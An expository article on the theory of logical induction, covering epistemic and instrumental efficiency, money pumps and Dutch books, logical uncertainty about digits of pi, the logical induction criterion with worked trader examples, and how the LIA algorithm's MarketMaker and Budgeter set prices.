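# Logical induction: a model of ideal prediction without goals

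## Background: two kinds of efficiency and the problem of logical uncertainty

Logical induction is a mathematical theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to logical and mathematical statements it has neither proved nor refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory and treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader running an efficient program can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

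That definition involves no goals or actions. Theories of rationality usually treat good belief and good choice as parts of one ideal agent, so a definition of good belief alone raises the question of how separable the two are. Making this question precise requires some vocabulary from decision theory and logic, and an account of why ordinary probability theory fails for a reasoner that has not finished thinking.

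### Efficiency in belief and in action

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI who co-founded the institute, distinguishes epistemic rationality (systematically making one's beliefs more accurate) from instrumental rationality (systematically achieving what one values). Both come in degrees. In *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, he defines a threshold for each, which an agent meets or doesn't meet relative to a particular observer and within a particular domain.

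An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of the errors in its estimates. Its estimates may still be badly wrong. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but you should not expect to know in advance that its guess will be 10% too high. The superintelligence could use any reasoning that revealed the bias to you and correct its guess. This assumes that the agent can learn a model of the world at least as predictive as any that humans use. If the truth sometimes lay among hypotheses that only humans could form, humans would make better predictions than the agent in those cases.

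The nearest everyday example is the price of a heavily traded asset. Yudkowsky thinks that if your uncle claims to have a repeatable method for predicting 10% moves in S&P 500 stocks a month ahead, you should conclude that he is mistaken. Prices do crash, and in that sense the market was wrong the day before, but nobody can reliably tell you beforehand which way the correction will go.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose someone claims that a machine built to make paperclips would follow plan X, and you can see a plan Y that should yield more paperclips. You can infer that the machine will not follow X, unless X is better than it looks or Y has a flaw. It may not follow Y either, because there may be a better plan that you haven't thought of. A modern chess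 program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if one of its moves looks like a blunder, the player has probably missed something.

Markets have no analogue of this second property, because prices do not select strategies. Nobody knows how to fund a well-traded market with a hundred million dollars and have it design a liquid fluoride thorium reactor so well that any supposedly better design must have a flaw. Companies choose strategies, and they often choose badly. Arbital notes that when a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had known for years to be a mistake, its share price commonly rises at once. Those investors had no way to profit from correcting the error, so it persisted.

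So a liquid market seems to predict well without a plan, though the traders who set its price all want money. The example leaves open whether prediction is possible without any goals.

### Coherent choice and the money pump

Instrumental efficiency compares an agent with an observer. Decision theorists more often ask whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. A common test is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one, based on its own preferences, but that together are certain to leave it worse off.

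Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with a dean who has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay. But the candidate also prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the prestige. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

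A candidate who foresaw the whole series of offers could avoid the loss. Taking B at the second step would lead to paying for A at the third, and the candidate prefers C to A with less money, so the candidate would stop at C. Gustafsson repairs the argument by putting the payment first. The dean offers to let the candidate keep A for good in return for a small fee. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B, and if the candidate refuses that too, the dean will offer C in place of A. The candidate reasons backwards. At the last offer, the candidate would take C over A, so at the second offer the candidate would accept B, which beats C. Refusing the fee therefore means ending up with B, and the candidate prefers A minus the fee to B. So the candidate pays to keep A, though refusing all three offers would have kept it for free.

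Losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson therefore requires that the exploiter in arguments of this kind not rely on information the agent lacks, a condition that will matter for the digits of pi.

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed what fully consistent preferences amount to. Their theorem concerns prospects, which are lotteries over outcomes, and it has four axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. Independence requires that mixing two prospects with the same chance of a third leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that no prospect be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it would always settle a choice.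 If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X and the sums run over all outcomes. The function u is the agent's utility function, fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem gives the consequences of the axioms and no reason to accept them. Money pumps are supposed to supply the reason, and Gustafsson finds compelling ones for the first three axioms but only something close to one for continuity.

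An agent is instrumentally coherent if its choices fit one utility function and one set of probabilities, so that no series of trades it accepts leaves it with a sure loss. Coherence doesn't determine what the agent should want. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a one-cent money pump that exploits someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings, and notes that at least six rankings of the toppings would avoid the loss. Coherence also implies nothing about what goes on inside the agent. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget must act as though a life had a consistent dollar price, at least when the options are small enough to compare, though he may never have let himself think of such a number.

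If an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to some observer, that observer won't see it pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, because the observer could point out how to avoid the mistake. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but if a powerful machine's lapses are too subtle for humans to notice, humans may as well model it as coherent. But an agent can be coherent without being efficient, like a chess player who consistently wants only to win but loses every game.

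### Dutch books and the price of a digit

The other half of coherence concerns probabilities, and the classical test for them also uses bets. Under the convention Alan Hájek describes, if your credence (degree of belief) in heads is ½, you value a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents, whether you are buying or selling. A Dutch book is a set of bets at your own prices that guarantees you a net loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent has credence 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. A bookie sells the agent a $1 bet on each, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent loses two cents either way.

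Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in a 1937 work, used this kind of argument to defend the axioms of probability. In their usual form, the axioms require that no probability is negative, that every logical truth has probability 1, and that when A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Credences that break these rules are open to a Dutch book.

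The second rule causes the trouble. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why with a computer whose program you know but whose output you don't. If the output depends on a coin toss you did not see, you have empirical uncertainty, which thinking will not remove. But suppose the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and you have not worked it out. Then you have logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know, and thinking alone should reduce it. Mathematicians face this kind of uncertainty all the time. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, many people were inclined to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, but probability theory does not explain how much to raise it.

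Standard probability theory has no account of logical uncertainty because its laws require a probability of 1 for every true mathematical claim and 0 for every false one. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A true mathematical claim holds in every possible state of the world, so φ holds in every state in which 1 + 1 = 2. In logical terms, "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. Whenever A implies B, the laws of probability require P(A) ≤ P(B), so P(φ) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1. A perfect Bayesian, meaning a reasoner whose credences obey these laws exactly, must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives P(φ) = 0. In both cases, the laws rule out a credence of about 10%, which is the sensible one for someone who has not calculated the digit.

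The betting version is just as demanding. Suppose you price φ at 10 cents. If the digit is a 7, a bookie buys a share from you for 10 cents and you owe $1, so you lose 90 cents in every possible world. If it is not, the bookie sells you a share and you lose the 10 cents in every possible world. You are safe from Dutch books only if you are logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical and mathematical truth from the outset.

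### From Good to Eells

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 also proposed a weaker form of coherence for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage, whose axioms had done much to establish the theory of personal probability, raised it in 1967. Ian Hacking, in a paper of the same year, quotes him as saying that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

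Hacking replied that the difficulty concerned logical consequence in general, not just pi. He proposed requiring P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. A reasoner who gave the digit a 95% chance of being a 7 for no reason would satisfy the relaxed rule but would clearly be making a mistake. In the absence of better information, Savage had wanted probabilities to match the rate at which similar claims turn out true, which for a digit of pi is one in ten.

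Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), argued that logical omniscience is not a harmless simplification, even though Bayesian theory is about learning from observation rather than mathematics. He started from a puzzle of Clark Glymour's. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Call the theory T and the anomaly e. Bayes' theorem gives P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e). Since everyone was already certain of e, both P(e) and P(e given T) equal 1, so P(T given e) is just P(T). This implies that the old evidence could not support the new theory, yet explaining the anomaly clearly raised Einstein's confidence in it.

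Garber argued that Einstein's confidence rose when he discovered a logical relation between his theory and the anomaly, that the first entailed the second. A logically omniscient reasoner can never make such a discovery, because it knows every consequence of a theory as soon as it considers the theory. Assuming logical omniscience therefore undermines the account of empirical science too. Garber also thought the assumption unfair on its face, writing that it should be no more irrational not to know the least prime above a million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

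He considered two ways for a Bayesian to learn logic, and each had a serious problem. The reasoner might update on a newly proved implication as on any other evidence. But if coherence has already given that implication probability 1, updating on it changes nothing. Or the reasoner might treat coherence as a goal for its probabilities to approach over time. Then very little constrains its beliefs today, and the model offers almost no guidance on how learning that T entails e should change its credence in T.

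In 1990, Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's arguments and Hacking's solution. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) rely on his observation, as they report it in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that a bookie can make a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Under Gustafsson's condition on money pumps, losing to a better-informed exploiter need not show that anything is wrong with you, so the classical test is too strict for anyone who has to calculate. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test. Logical induction attempts to supply one by restricting the bookies to those that an efficient program can produce.

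### Theorems, independent sentences and polynomial time

Two notions from mathematics give precise meanings to "has not yet worked it out" and "efficient". In logic, a theory is a list of axioms in a formal language, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem is a sentence that follows from the axioms by a finite series of permitted steps. A program can search for theorems by writing out all possible proofs one after another, though it may take an impractically long time to reach any given one. Either φ, the sentence about the digit of pi, or its negation is a theorem, and a long enough calculation will establish which.

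Other sentences are independent of the theory, meaning that neither the sentence nor its negation is a theorem. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that theories like Peano arithmetic have such sentences if they are consistent, and one of them is the statement that the theory is consistent. Searching longer for a proof will not settle an independent sentence, but a reasoner that assigns probabilities to every sentence in the language must still give it a probability. In general, the reasoner has no way to tell in advance whether a hard conjecture is provable, refutable or independent.

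An algorithm counts as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. For a problem of size 100, a cubic algorithm needs about a million steps, while an algorithm whose steps double with each unit of size needs more than 10^30, which is far too many to be practical. A logically omniscient reasoner would have to be certain of every logical truth, including formulas that are true by virtue of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Checking such a formula by trying every combination of true and false for its parts takes 2^100 trials if there are 100 parts, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for all formulas. So even being certain of only these simple truths would take an infeasible amount of work by any known method.

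The relation between predicting and choosing raises three questions. The first is whether ideal prediction can be defined without preferences, given that the classical definitions rest on bets and bettors want to win. The second is whether a system that meets such a definition can have incoherent choices, or no choices to make. The third is whether the answers still hold when the system has limited computation, and when its predictions affect the events they are about.

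## The logical induction criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor over that deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues build up to the criterion through a series of definitions, the most important of which is exploitation. The criterion resembles the classical ban on Dutch books, but considers only bookies whose strategies are efficiently computable. It also differs in other ways, some of which make it harder to satisfy.

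### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Take a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic. A pricing is a computable function P that gives every sentence φ of the language a rational number P(φ) between 0 and 1. If P(φ) = 0.75, anyone can buy or sell a $1 share in φ for 75 cents. A market is a computable sequence of pricings

P_1, P_2, P_3, …

with one for each day. Read as a belief, P_n(φ) is the reasoner's probability for φ on day n. The definition does not require one day's prices to make sense together, so a market may price both φ and its negation at 90 cents.

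Dating beliefs by day distinguishes what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can say whether a long sum of ones is even. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. Its beliefs on day n are the numbers in column n, even if it would have written different ones with another hour to think.

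News about which sentences are true comes from a deductive process, a growing sequence of lists

D_1 ⊆ D_2 ⊆ D_3 ⊆ …

in which each D_n is a finite set of sentences that a program can compute. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Nothing in the definition requires the sentences to come from proofs, and a record of coin tosses would do as well.

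Traders hold shares in sentences that the deductive process has not settled, and the theory uses worlds to value those shares. A world W labels every sentence true (1) or false (0). It is plausible on day n if its labels respect Boolean logic and it labels every sentence in D_n true. The set of worlds plausible on day n is written PC(D_n), short for "propositionally consistent".

Boolean logic covers only "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". It treats an equation, or a claim that begins "for every x", as a single block with no internal structure. A world in which φ and "not φ" are both true is never plausible, but a world in which the 87,653rd digit of pi is both a 7 and a 3 stays plausible until the deductive process lists enough sentences to rule it out. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this lenient standard because a limited reasoner can't tell whether a world is fully consistent with a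 theory, and can only check a finite part of the world against a finite list. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds. In the standard example, the worlds that stay plausible on every day are exactly those consistent with Peano arithmetic.

### Orders and traders

Suppose φ costs 40 cents today and ψ costs 30 cents. A trader who buys three shares of φ and sells two of ψ pays $1.20, receives 60 cents, and is 60 cents out of pocket. Garrabrant and colleagues write the whole transaction as one expression,

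−0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ.

Replacing each sentence that is true in a world with 1 and each false one with 0 gives the trade's value in that world. The trade is worth $2.40 if φ is true and ψ is false, and −$2.60 if φ is false and ψ is true. Replacing the sentences with today's prices gives exactly zero, so every trade is fair by the reasoner's own probabilities.

In general, a trading strategy for day n is an affine combination of sentences, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum:

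T_n = c + ξ_1φ_1 + … + ξ_kφ_k, where c = −(ξ_1P_n(φ_1) + … + ξ_kP_n(φ_k)).

The constant c is the cash term, which records what the trader pays or receives. The weights ξ_1, …, ξ_k are the numbers of shares bought, with negative numbers for sales. Each weight is a formula whose inputs are the market's prices up to day n, so the strategy can respond to those prices. A formula can contain prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that can never divide by zero. For instance, with the weight max(0, P_6(φ) − P_7(ψ)), the trader buys shares only if the price of φ on day 6 was higher than the price of ψ on day 7. If those prices were 50 and 20 cents, the trader buys 0.3 shares.

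A simple strategy of this kind trades φ against its double negation, "not not φ", which has the same truth value in every plausible world. The trader buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with the number equal to the price gap. If φ costs 40 cents and its double negation 55 cents, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ and sells 0.15 of the other. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, and the trader keeps 2.25 cents. The order shrinks smoothly to nothing as the gap closes. Every permitted formula is continuous in this way, which makes it possible to find prices at which traders have nothing to gain.

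A trader is a sequence of trading strategies (T_1, T_2, T_3, …), one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out T_n in a number of steps polynomial in n. For example, a program that takes n³ steps takes a thousand on day 10 and a billion on day 1,000. The polynomial can differ from trader to trader, and no single polynomial bounds them all.

The trading rules favour the traders. The market must buy and sell at the same price, in any quantity, and orders do not move the price. Traders need no starting capital and may go into debt. However, the market must be computable but has no time limit, so it may take far longer to set a day's prices than any trader takes to choose a day's orders.

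### Exploitation

After n days, the trader's net worth in a world W is

W(T_1(P) + T_2(P) + … + T_n(P)),

where T_i(P) is the order that the trader's strategy for day i produces at the market's actual prices. Different worlds usually give different answers.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who knows basic arithmetic but doubts Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, its negation at 5 cents and the conjecture at 98 cents. The trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the deductive process has listed "1 + 1 = 2", the holding is worth, after subtracting that cost, $1.53 in worlds where the conjecture is false and 53 cents in worlds where it is true. Before that, it was worth −$6.47 in the worst plausible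 worlds, where 1 + 1 ≠ 2.

A trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set

{ W(T_1(P) + … + T_n(P)) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(D_n) }

is bounded below but not bounded above. There must be some floor that the trader's net worth never falls through, on any day and in any world plausible on that day. And there must be no ceiling, so for any sum you name, on some day and in some plausible world the trader is worth more than that.

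A trader exploits a market if its losses stay within a fixed limit in every plausible world and, for any amount, its gains exceed that amount at some time in at least one plausible world. A trader can therefore exploit a market without ever being sure of a profit.

### Four traders at work

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process first lists the sentence on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50. Worlds in which 1 + 1 = 2 is false are still plausible, and in those worlds the trader's net worth is −$4.50. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained 50 cents per share, or $5 on day 10 and $50 on day 100. Its net worth never falls below −$4.50 and grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the sentence first appeared on day t instead, the lowest net worth would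 be −$0.50 × (t − 1), which is finite however long the proof takes.

The market can still avoid exploitation by correcting the price. If it raised the price to $1 on day 20 and kept it there, the trader would make no more than the $9.50 it had made by day 19. The criterion allows the market to lose this or any other finite amount.

The profits in this example come from a sentence that the deductive process eventually lists, so it is natural to think of the market paying $1 a share when that happens. Garrabrant and colleagues give another example to show that exploitation doesn't depend on payment. Let φ and ψ be two sentences that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it can prove "φ or ψ". (It cannot refute either of them, since refuting φ would prove ψ.) A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 altogether. The holding is

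−5 + 10φ + 10ψ.

While worlds in which both sentences are false remain plausible, the holding may be worth −$5. Once the deductive process has listed "φ or ψ", at least one sentence is true in every plausible world, so the holding is worth at least $5. If the trader can place the same order every day, its net worth is at least $500 after 100 days and grows without limit. The deductive process will never settle either sentence, so no share will ever pay out, but the definition still counts the profit because the trader has it in every plausible world.

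However, a trader does not exploit the market by steadily buying shares of a single undecidable sentence at a constant positive price. Let φ be independent of Peano arithmetic, and suppose the market always prices it at 40 cents. A trader who buys one share a day has spent $40 on 100 shares after 100 days, which leaves it $60 ahead if φ is true and $40 behind if φ is false. After a million days, the figures are $600,000 and −$400,000. Both outcomes stay plausible for ever, so the trader's possible losses grow without limit along with its possible gains, and exploiting the market requires the losses to stay bounded. The same is true at a constant price of 1 cent or 99 cents.

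Other traders constrain the prices by limiting how much money they risk. If the price of φ swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents and sell it at 60. Each round would earn 20 cents whether φ is true or false, and the trader would never have more than one share at risk, so the price has to settle down.

If φ can be neither proved nor disproved, a logical inductor's price for it can't settle at zero. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with $1 who spends 50 cents on a share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on. The trader can never lose more than its dollar. But if the price keeps falling towards zero, the trader keeps buying shares, and its net worth grows without limit in worlds where φ is true. Those worlds remain plausible because φ is never disproved, so the trader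 exploits the market even though φ is never proved.

In the last case, the reasoner is perfectly coherent and still fails. Take a language whose basic sentences are b_1, b_2, b_3, …, where b_n is the claim that the nth toss of a coin lands heads. On day n the market prices b_n, and the next day the deductive process lists the result. The coin lands heads every time. The reasoner updates its probabilities on each result by the ordinary rules, but it treats the tosses as independent and fair, so it keeps pricing the next toss at 50 cents.

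A bookie cannot make a classical Dutch book against this reasoner, because its probabilities obey the axioms every day and any bet on the next toss might lose. But a trader can exploit the market by buying one share of b_n on each day n. After n days, the first n − 1 shares have each earned 50 cents, and the newest will gain or lose 50 cents, depending on a toss that is still open. At worst the trader's net worth is $0.50 × n − $1, which is lowest on the first day, at −50 cents, and reaches $49 by day 100.

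To stop this trader, the reasoner must learn quickly that the coin favours heads. Laplace's rule of succession, a classic method for learning from repeated trials, is coherent but learns too slowly. After n − 1 heads in a row, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of n/(n + 1), so the prices are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching $1. The same trader now earns 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … dollars while never risking more than $1. This sum grows without limit, though it reaches only about $13 after a million days. Laplace's rule therefore also fails the criterion, which here requires the daily gaps between the price and $1 to add up to a finite total.

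The reasoner also cannot price heads at exactly $1 from the start, because shares in tails would then be free. A trader could take n of them on day n without risk. On that day, a world in which the toss lands tails would still be plausible, and in that world the shares would be worth $n. They would be worthless the next day, but by then the trader would have n + 1 new ones. The criterion therefore rules out unfounded certainty as well as slow learning.

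A theorem in the 2016 paper generalises these results by comparing a logical inductor with the universal semimeasure, Ray Solomonoff's idealised predictor, which mixes all computable patterns and gives simpler ones more weight. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for events the theory leaves open, the inductor's limiting probability for any sequence is at least some fixed fraction of the semimeasure's. "Always heads" is a very simple pattern, so the inductor's limiting probability for a run of heads never falls below a certain positive number, however long the run is. By contrast, the fair-coin reasoner initially gives a run of 100 heads a probability of less than one in 10^30, and Laplace's rule gives it 1 in 101. Both figures shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

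### The criterion and the classical Dutch book test

Classical coherence requires certainty about every theorem, so a coherent reasoner who accepts Peano arithmetic can be unsure only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes this as uncertainty about which model of the axioms (a structure that satisfies them) is the true system of numbers.

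Logical induction is more permissive, since it allows the reasoner to be incoherent on any given day and allows traders to make finite gains. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor is still an inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days. For example, you could set every price to zero on day 23. A bookie could then buy φ and "not φ" for nothing and be certain of $1, or buy a million of each and be certain of a million dollars. But any one trader's gain from that day is finite, so the market still satisfies the criterion.

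A logical inductor can also be incoherent every day. The 2016 algorithm, LIA, sets prices for finitely many sentences each day and gives every other sentence a default price of 0. So every day there are sentences priced at 0 along with their negations, and a bookie who found such a pair could make a Dutch book by buying both for nothing. LIA still satisfies the criterion because no efficient trader can keep finding such pairs forever. The prices are coherent only in the limit. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices satisfy the axioms of probability.

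The other relaxation limits who may bet. Eells's bookie needed only one unknown logical fact, but to exploit the market a trader needs an endless supply of them, and its program has to produce them in polynomial time. A trader with a single fact can buy shares in it every day only until the price catches up, which has to happen once the deductive process lists the fact.

A reasoner might price each of a series of claims about digits of pi at 10 cents, where computing the digit in the nth claim takes far longer than any polynomial in n. Someone who knew all of these digits could keep buying the true claims at that price forever, which makes the reasoner irrational by the classical standard. The logical induction criterion does not count this against the reasoner, provided that no shortcut to the digits exists, because no efficient program could place those bets. Efficient traders still affect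 the prices. Yuan notes that if an inductor's prices for such claims did not approach 10 cents, a bookie could bet on digit after digit and make money each time.

Garrabrant and colleagues and Yuan both describe the criterion as a weakening of the classical condition. The coin example shows that it is also stronger in some respects, since a reasoner can be coherent every day and still fail it. There are two reasons for this. First, classical coherence constrains how a reasoner's probabilities fit together but allows almost any starting probabilities, including ones that treat a coin's past as irrelevant to its future. The criterion considers an unlimited series of bets, so a reasoner who never learns a simple pattern fails it. Second, a classical bookie has to guarantee a gain in every case, while a trader has to guarantee only a limit on its losses. The coin trader would have lost money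 if the coin had kept landing tails, and it exploits the market only because of how the coin actually landed.

The criterion requires more than consistency. A reasoner must also be able to learn every pattern that an efficient program can bet on. Someone could accept the money-pump argument for coherence and still ask why this is required, since the reason is to predict well rather than to avoid sure losses.

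### What can vary

The choice of polynomial time is not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues use it because it has convenient mathematical properties. For example, a trader can run another efficient trader's program as part of its own and remain efficient. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give what they call "dumber" inductors that are faster to run, because the market would have to resist exploitation by fewer traders. A looser limit would give smarter inductors that are slower to run.

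A computable market needs some limit on its traders' computing time. A trader with unlimited time could run the market's program to find its prices, then bet on sentences about those prices that the market must misprice. An uncomputable market could be unexploitable by any computable trader. Even then, its prices need not reach their final values on the first day, because the criterion rules out unlimited profits but allows finite ones.

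According to slides from a coauthor's talk on the work, Garrabrant and colleagues found more generally that an algorithm can meet "fairly arbitrary" sets of inexploitability conditions, because the proof relies on a general fixed-point theorem and very little on the details of the traders. Coherence also does not have to be built in, according to the slides, since a system that balances its bets well enough will learn to imitate the rules of deduction that settle them.

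The criterion can also be defined without logic. *Universal Inductors* recasts the idea in terms of infinite strings of bits. The market becomes a sequence of probability distributions over these strings, so the reasoner's state on each day is a proper distribution and learning consists of the changes from one day to the next. Kosoy (2017), in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction*, proposes a slightly different version for more general mathematical spaces, on the grounds that the principles apply much more widely than the logical sentences and theories used to define them.

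There are also weaker and stronger forms of the criterion. A logical inductor's prices converge, but a market that used the limiting prices from the first day and never changed them would not be a logical inductor, because some efficient trader could exploit it. This can seem strange, since one might expect the limiting prices to be the best of all. Researchers who find it strange have considered a weak criterion that allows such constant prices.

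A universal criterion is stricter than the original, because it requires a procedure that succeeds whatever deductive process it receives. The original is relative to a single deductive process, so a reasoner could meet it through luck or foreknowledge. For example, a program could ignore the coin tosses it receives and run LIA on an invented record in which every toss is heads. Its prices satisfy the original criterion if the real coin always lands heads, but if the coin always lands tails, it will keep pricing heads near $1, and a trader who sells it one share a day will exploit it. LIA meets the universal criterion because its construction works for any deductive process. According to an unpublished result, which may need further technical assumptions, the weak criterion and the original become equivalent once each is made universal. If that is right, the choice between the weak and original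 criteria matters little for a reasoner that has to learn which kind of evidence it is receiving.

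## How a logical inductor is built

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm, LIA, uses three subroutines to set each day's prices. Budgeter scales back traders' trades so that each trader can lose only a fixed sum. TradingFirm merges a growing collection of these traders into one. MarketMaker then finds prices at which the merged trader's strategy gains almost nothing.

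MarketMaker sets each day's prices after it receives the trader's strategy. The strategy is a formula with those prices as inputs, so MarketMaker can first calculate what the trader would order at any prices.

### Prices that leave a trader nothing to gain

Suppose two traders are dealing in one sentence φ. At a price of p dollars, an optimist orders 0.9 − p shares and a pessimist orders 0.3 − p. A merged trader places half of the optimist's order and a quarter of the pessimist's, which comes to

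½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p.

This is zero at p = 0.70. At that price the optimist buys 0.2 shares and the pessimist sells 0.4. After weighting, each order is 0.1 shares, so they cancel. The merged trader holds no shares and gains nothing, whether φ is true or false.

Some traders would buy at any price. If a trader's order is 1.2 − p shares, for example, it never reaches zero, because the price p is at most $1. MarketMaker can then set the price at $1. The trader buys 0.2 shares at $1 each and cannot profit, because a share is never worth more than $1. Similarly, MarketMaker can set the price at $0 for a trader who would sell at any price.

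When there are many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of others, so MarketMaker has to find all the prices together. The proof that suitable prices exist uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. It states that a continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. Here each point of the cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1, one for each sentence in the strategy. The function adds to each price the number of shares the trader would order at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1:

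new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ ordered)).

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that adding shares to a price is odd, but it works. In the example, the function maps p to 0.525 + 0.25p, which leaves 0.70 unchanged. At any fixed point, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells it only if its price is $0. Neither trade can make a profit, so the whole order is worth at most zero in every world. This holds even in worlds that violate Boolean logic, because MarketMaker never uses the deductive process.

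The definition of a trader requires its trades to vary continuously with prices, because Brouwer's theorem does not cover functions that jump. Garrabrant and colleagues show why this matters with a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. If the market sets a price below 50 cents, χ is true and the trader's share is worth $1. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share. The trader gains at least 50 cents either way, and by trading on a new sentence of this kind every day, it would exploit any market.

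If a trader's orders vary continuously with price, and it buys at one price and sells at another, then it must order nothing at some price in between, and MarketMaker can choose that price. Continuity can be interpreted as a limit on how precisely traders see prices, so a tiny change in price cannot abruptly switch a trader from buying to selling.

MarketMaker cannot always use a fixed point as its prices, because prices must be rational numbers and a fixed point need not be rational. For instance, a trader who orders 0.5 − p² shares at price p stops trading only at p = 1/√2. MarketMaker instead tries one list of rational prices after another, and on day n it stops at the first list for which the order is worth at most 2^−n dollars in every world. The search always ends, because the value of the order changes continuously with the prices, so lists close enough to the fixed point pass the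 test. Each test is finite because an order for k sentences can take at most 2^k different values. The proof sets no limit on how long the search may take.

On day 1 the tolerance is 50 cents, and in the example with two traders even a price of $1 passes. By day 10 it is about a tenth of a cent, and any price from 69.6 to 70.1 cents passes. However many days pass, the tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to less than $1, so the trader's total gain stays below $1 in every world. MarketMaker can therefore protect a market against any one trader.

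### Limiting what a trader can lose

Giving MarketMaker the sum of all the traders is not enough, because a limit on the sum's gains does not limit the gains of each trader in it. Suppose a new claim appears every day, the deductive process lists it as true the next day, and the optimist and the pessimist place the same orders as before for each new claim. The price is 70 cents every day. The optimist earns 6 cents a day on 0.2 shares, and the pessimist loses 12 cents a day on 0.4. After weighting, both amounts are 3 cents, so the merged trader gains nothing and passes MarketMaker's test. But the optimist's own gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market.

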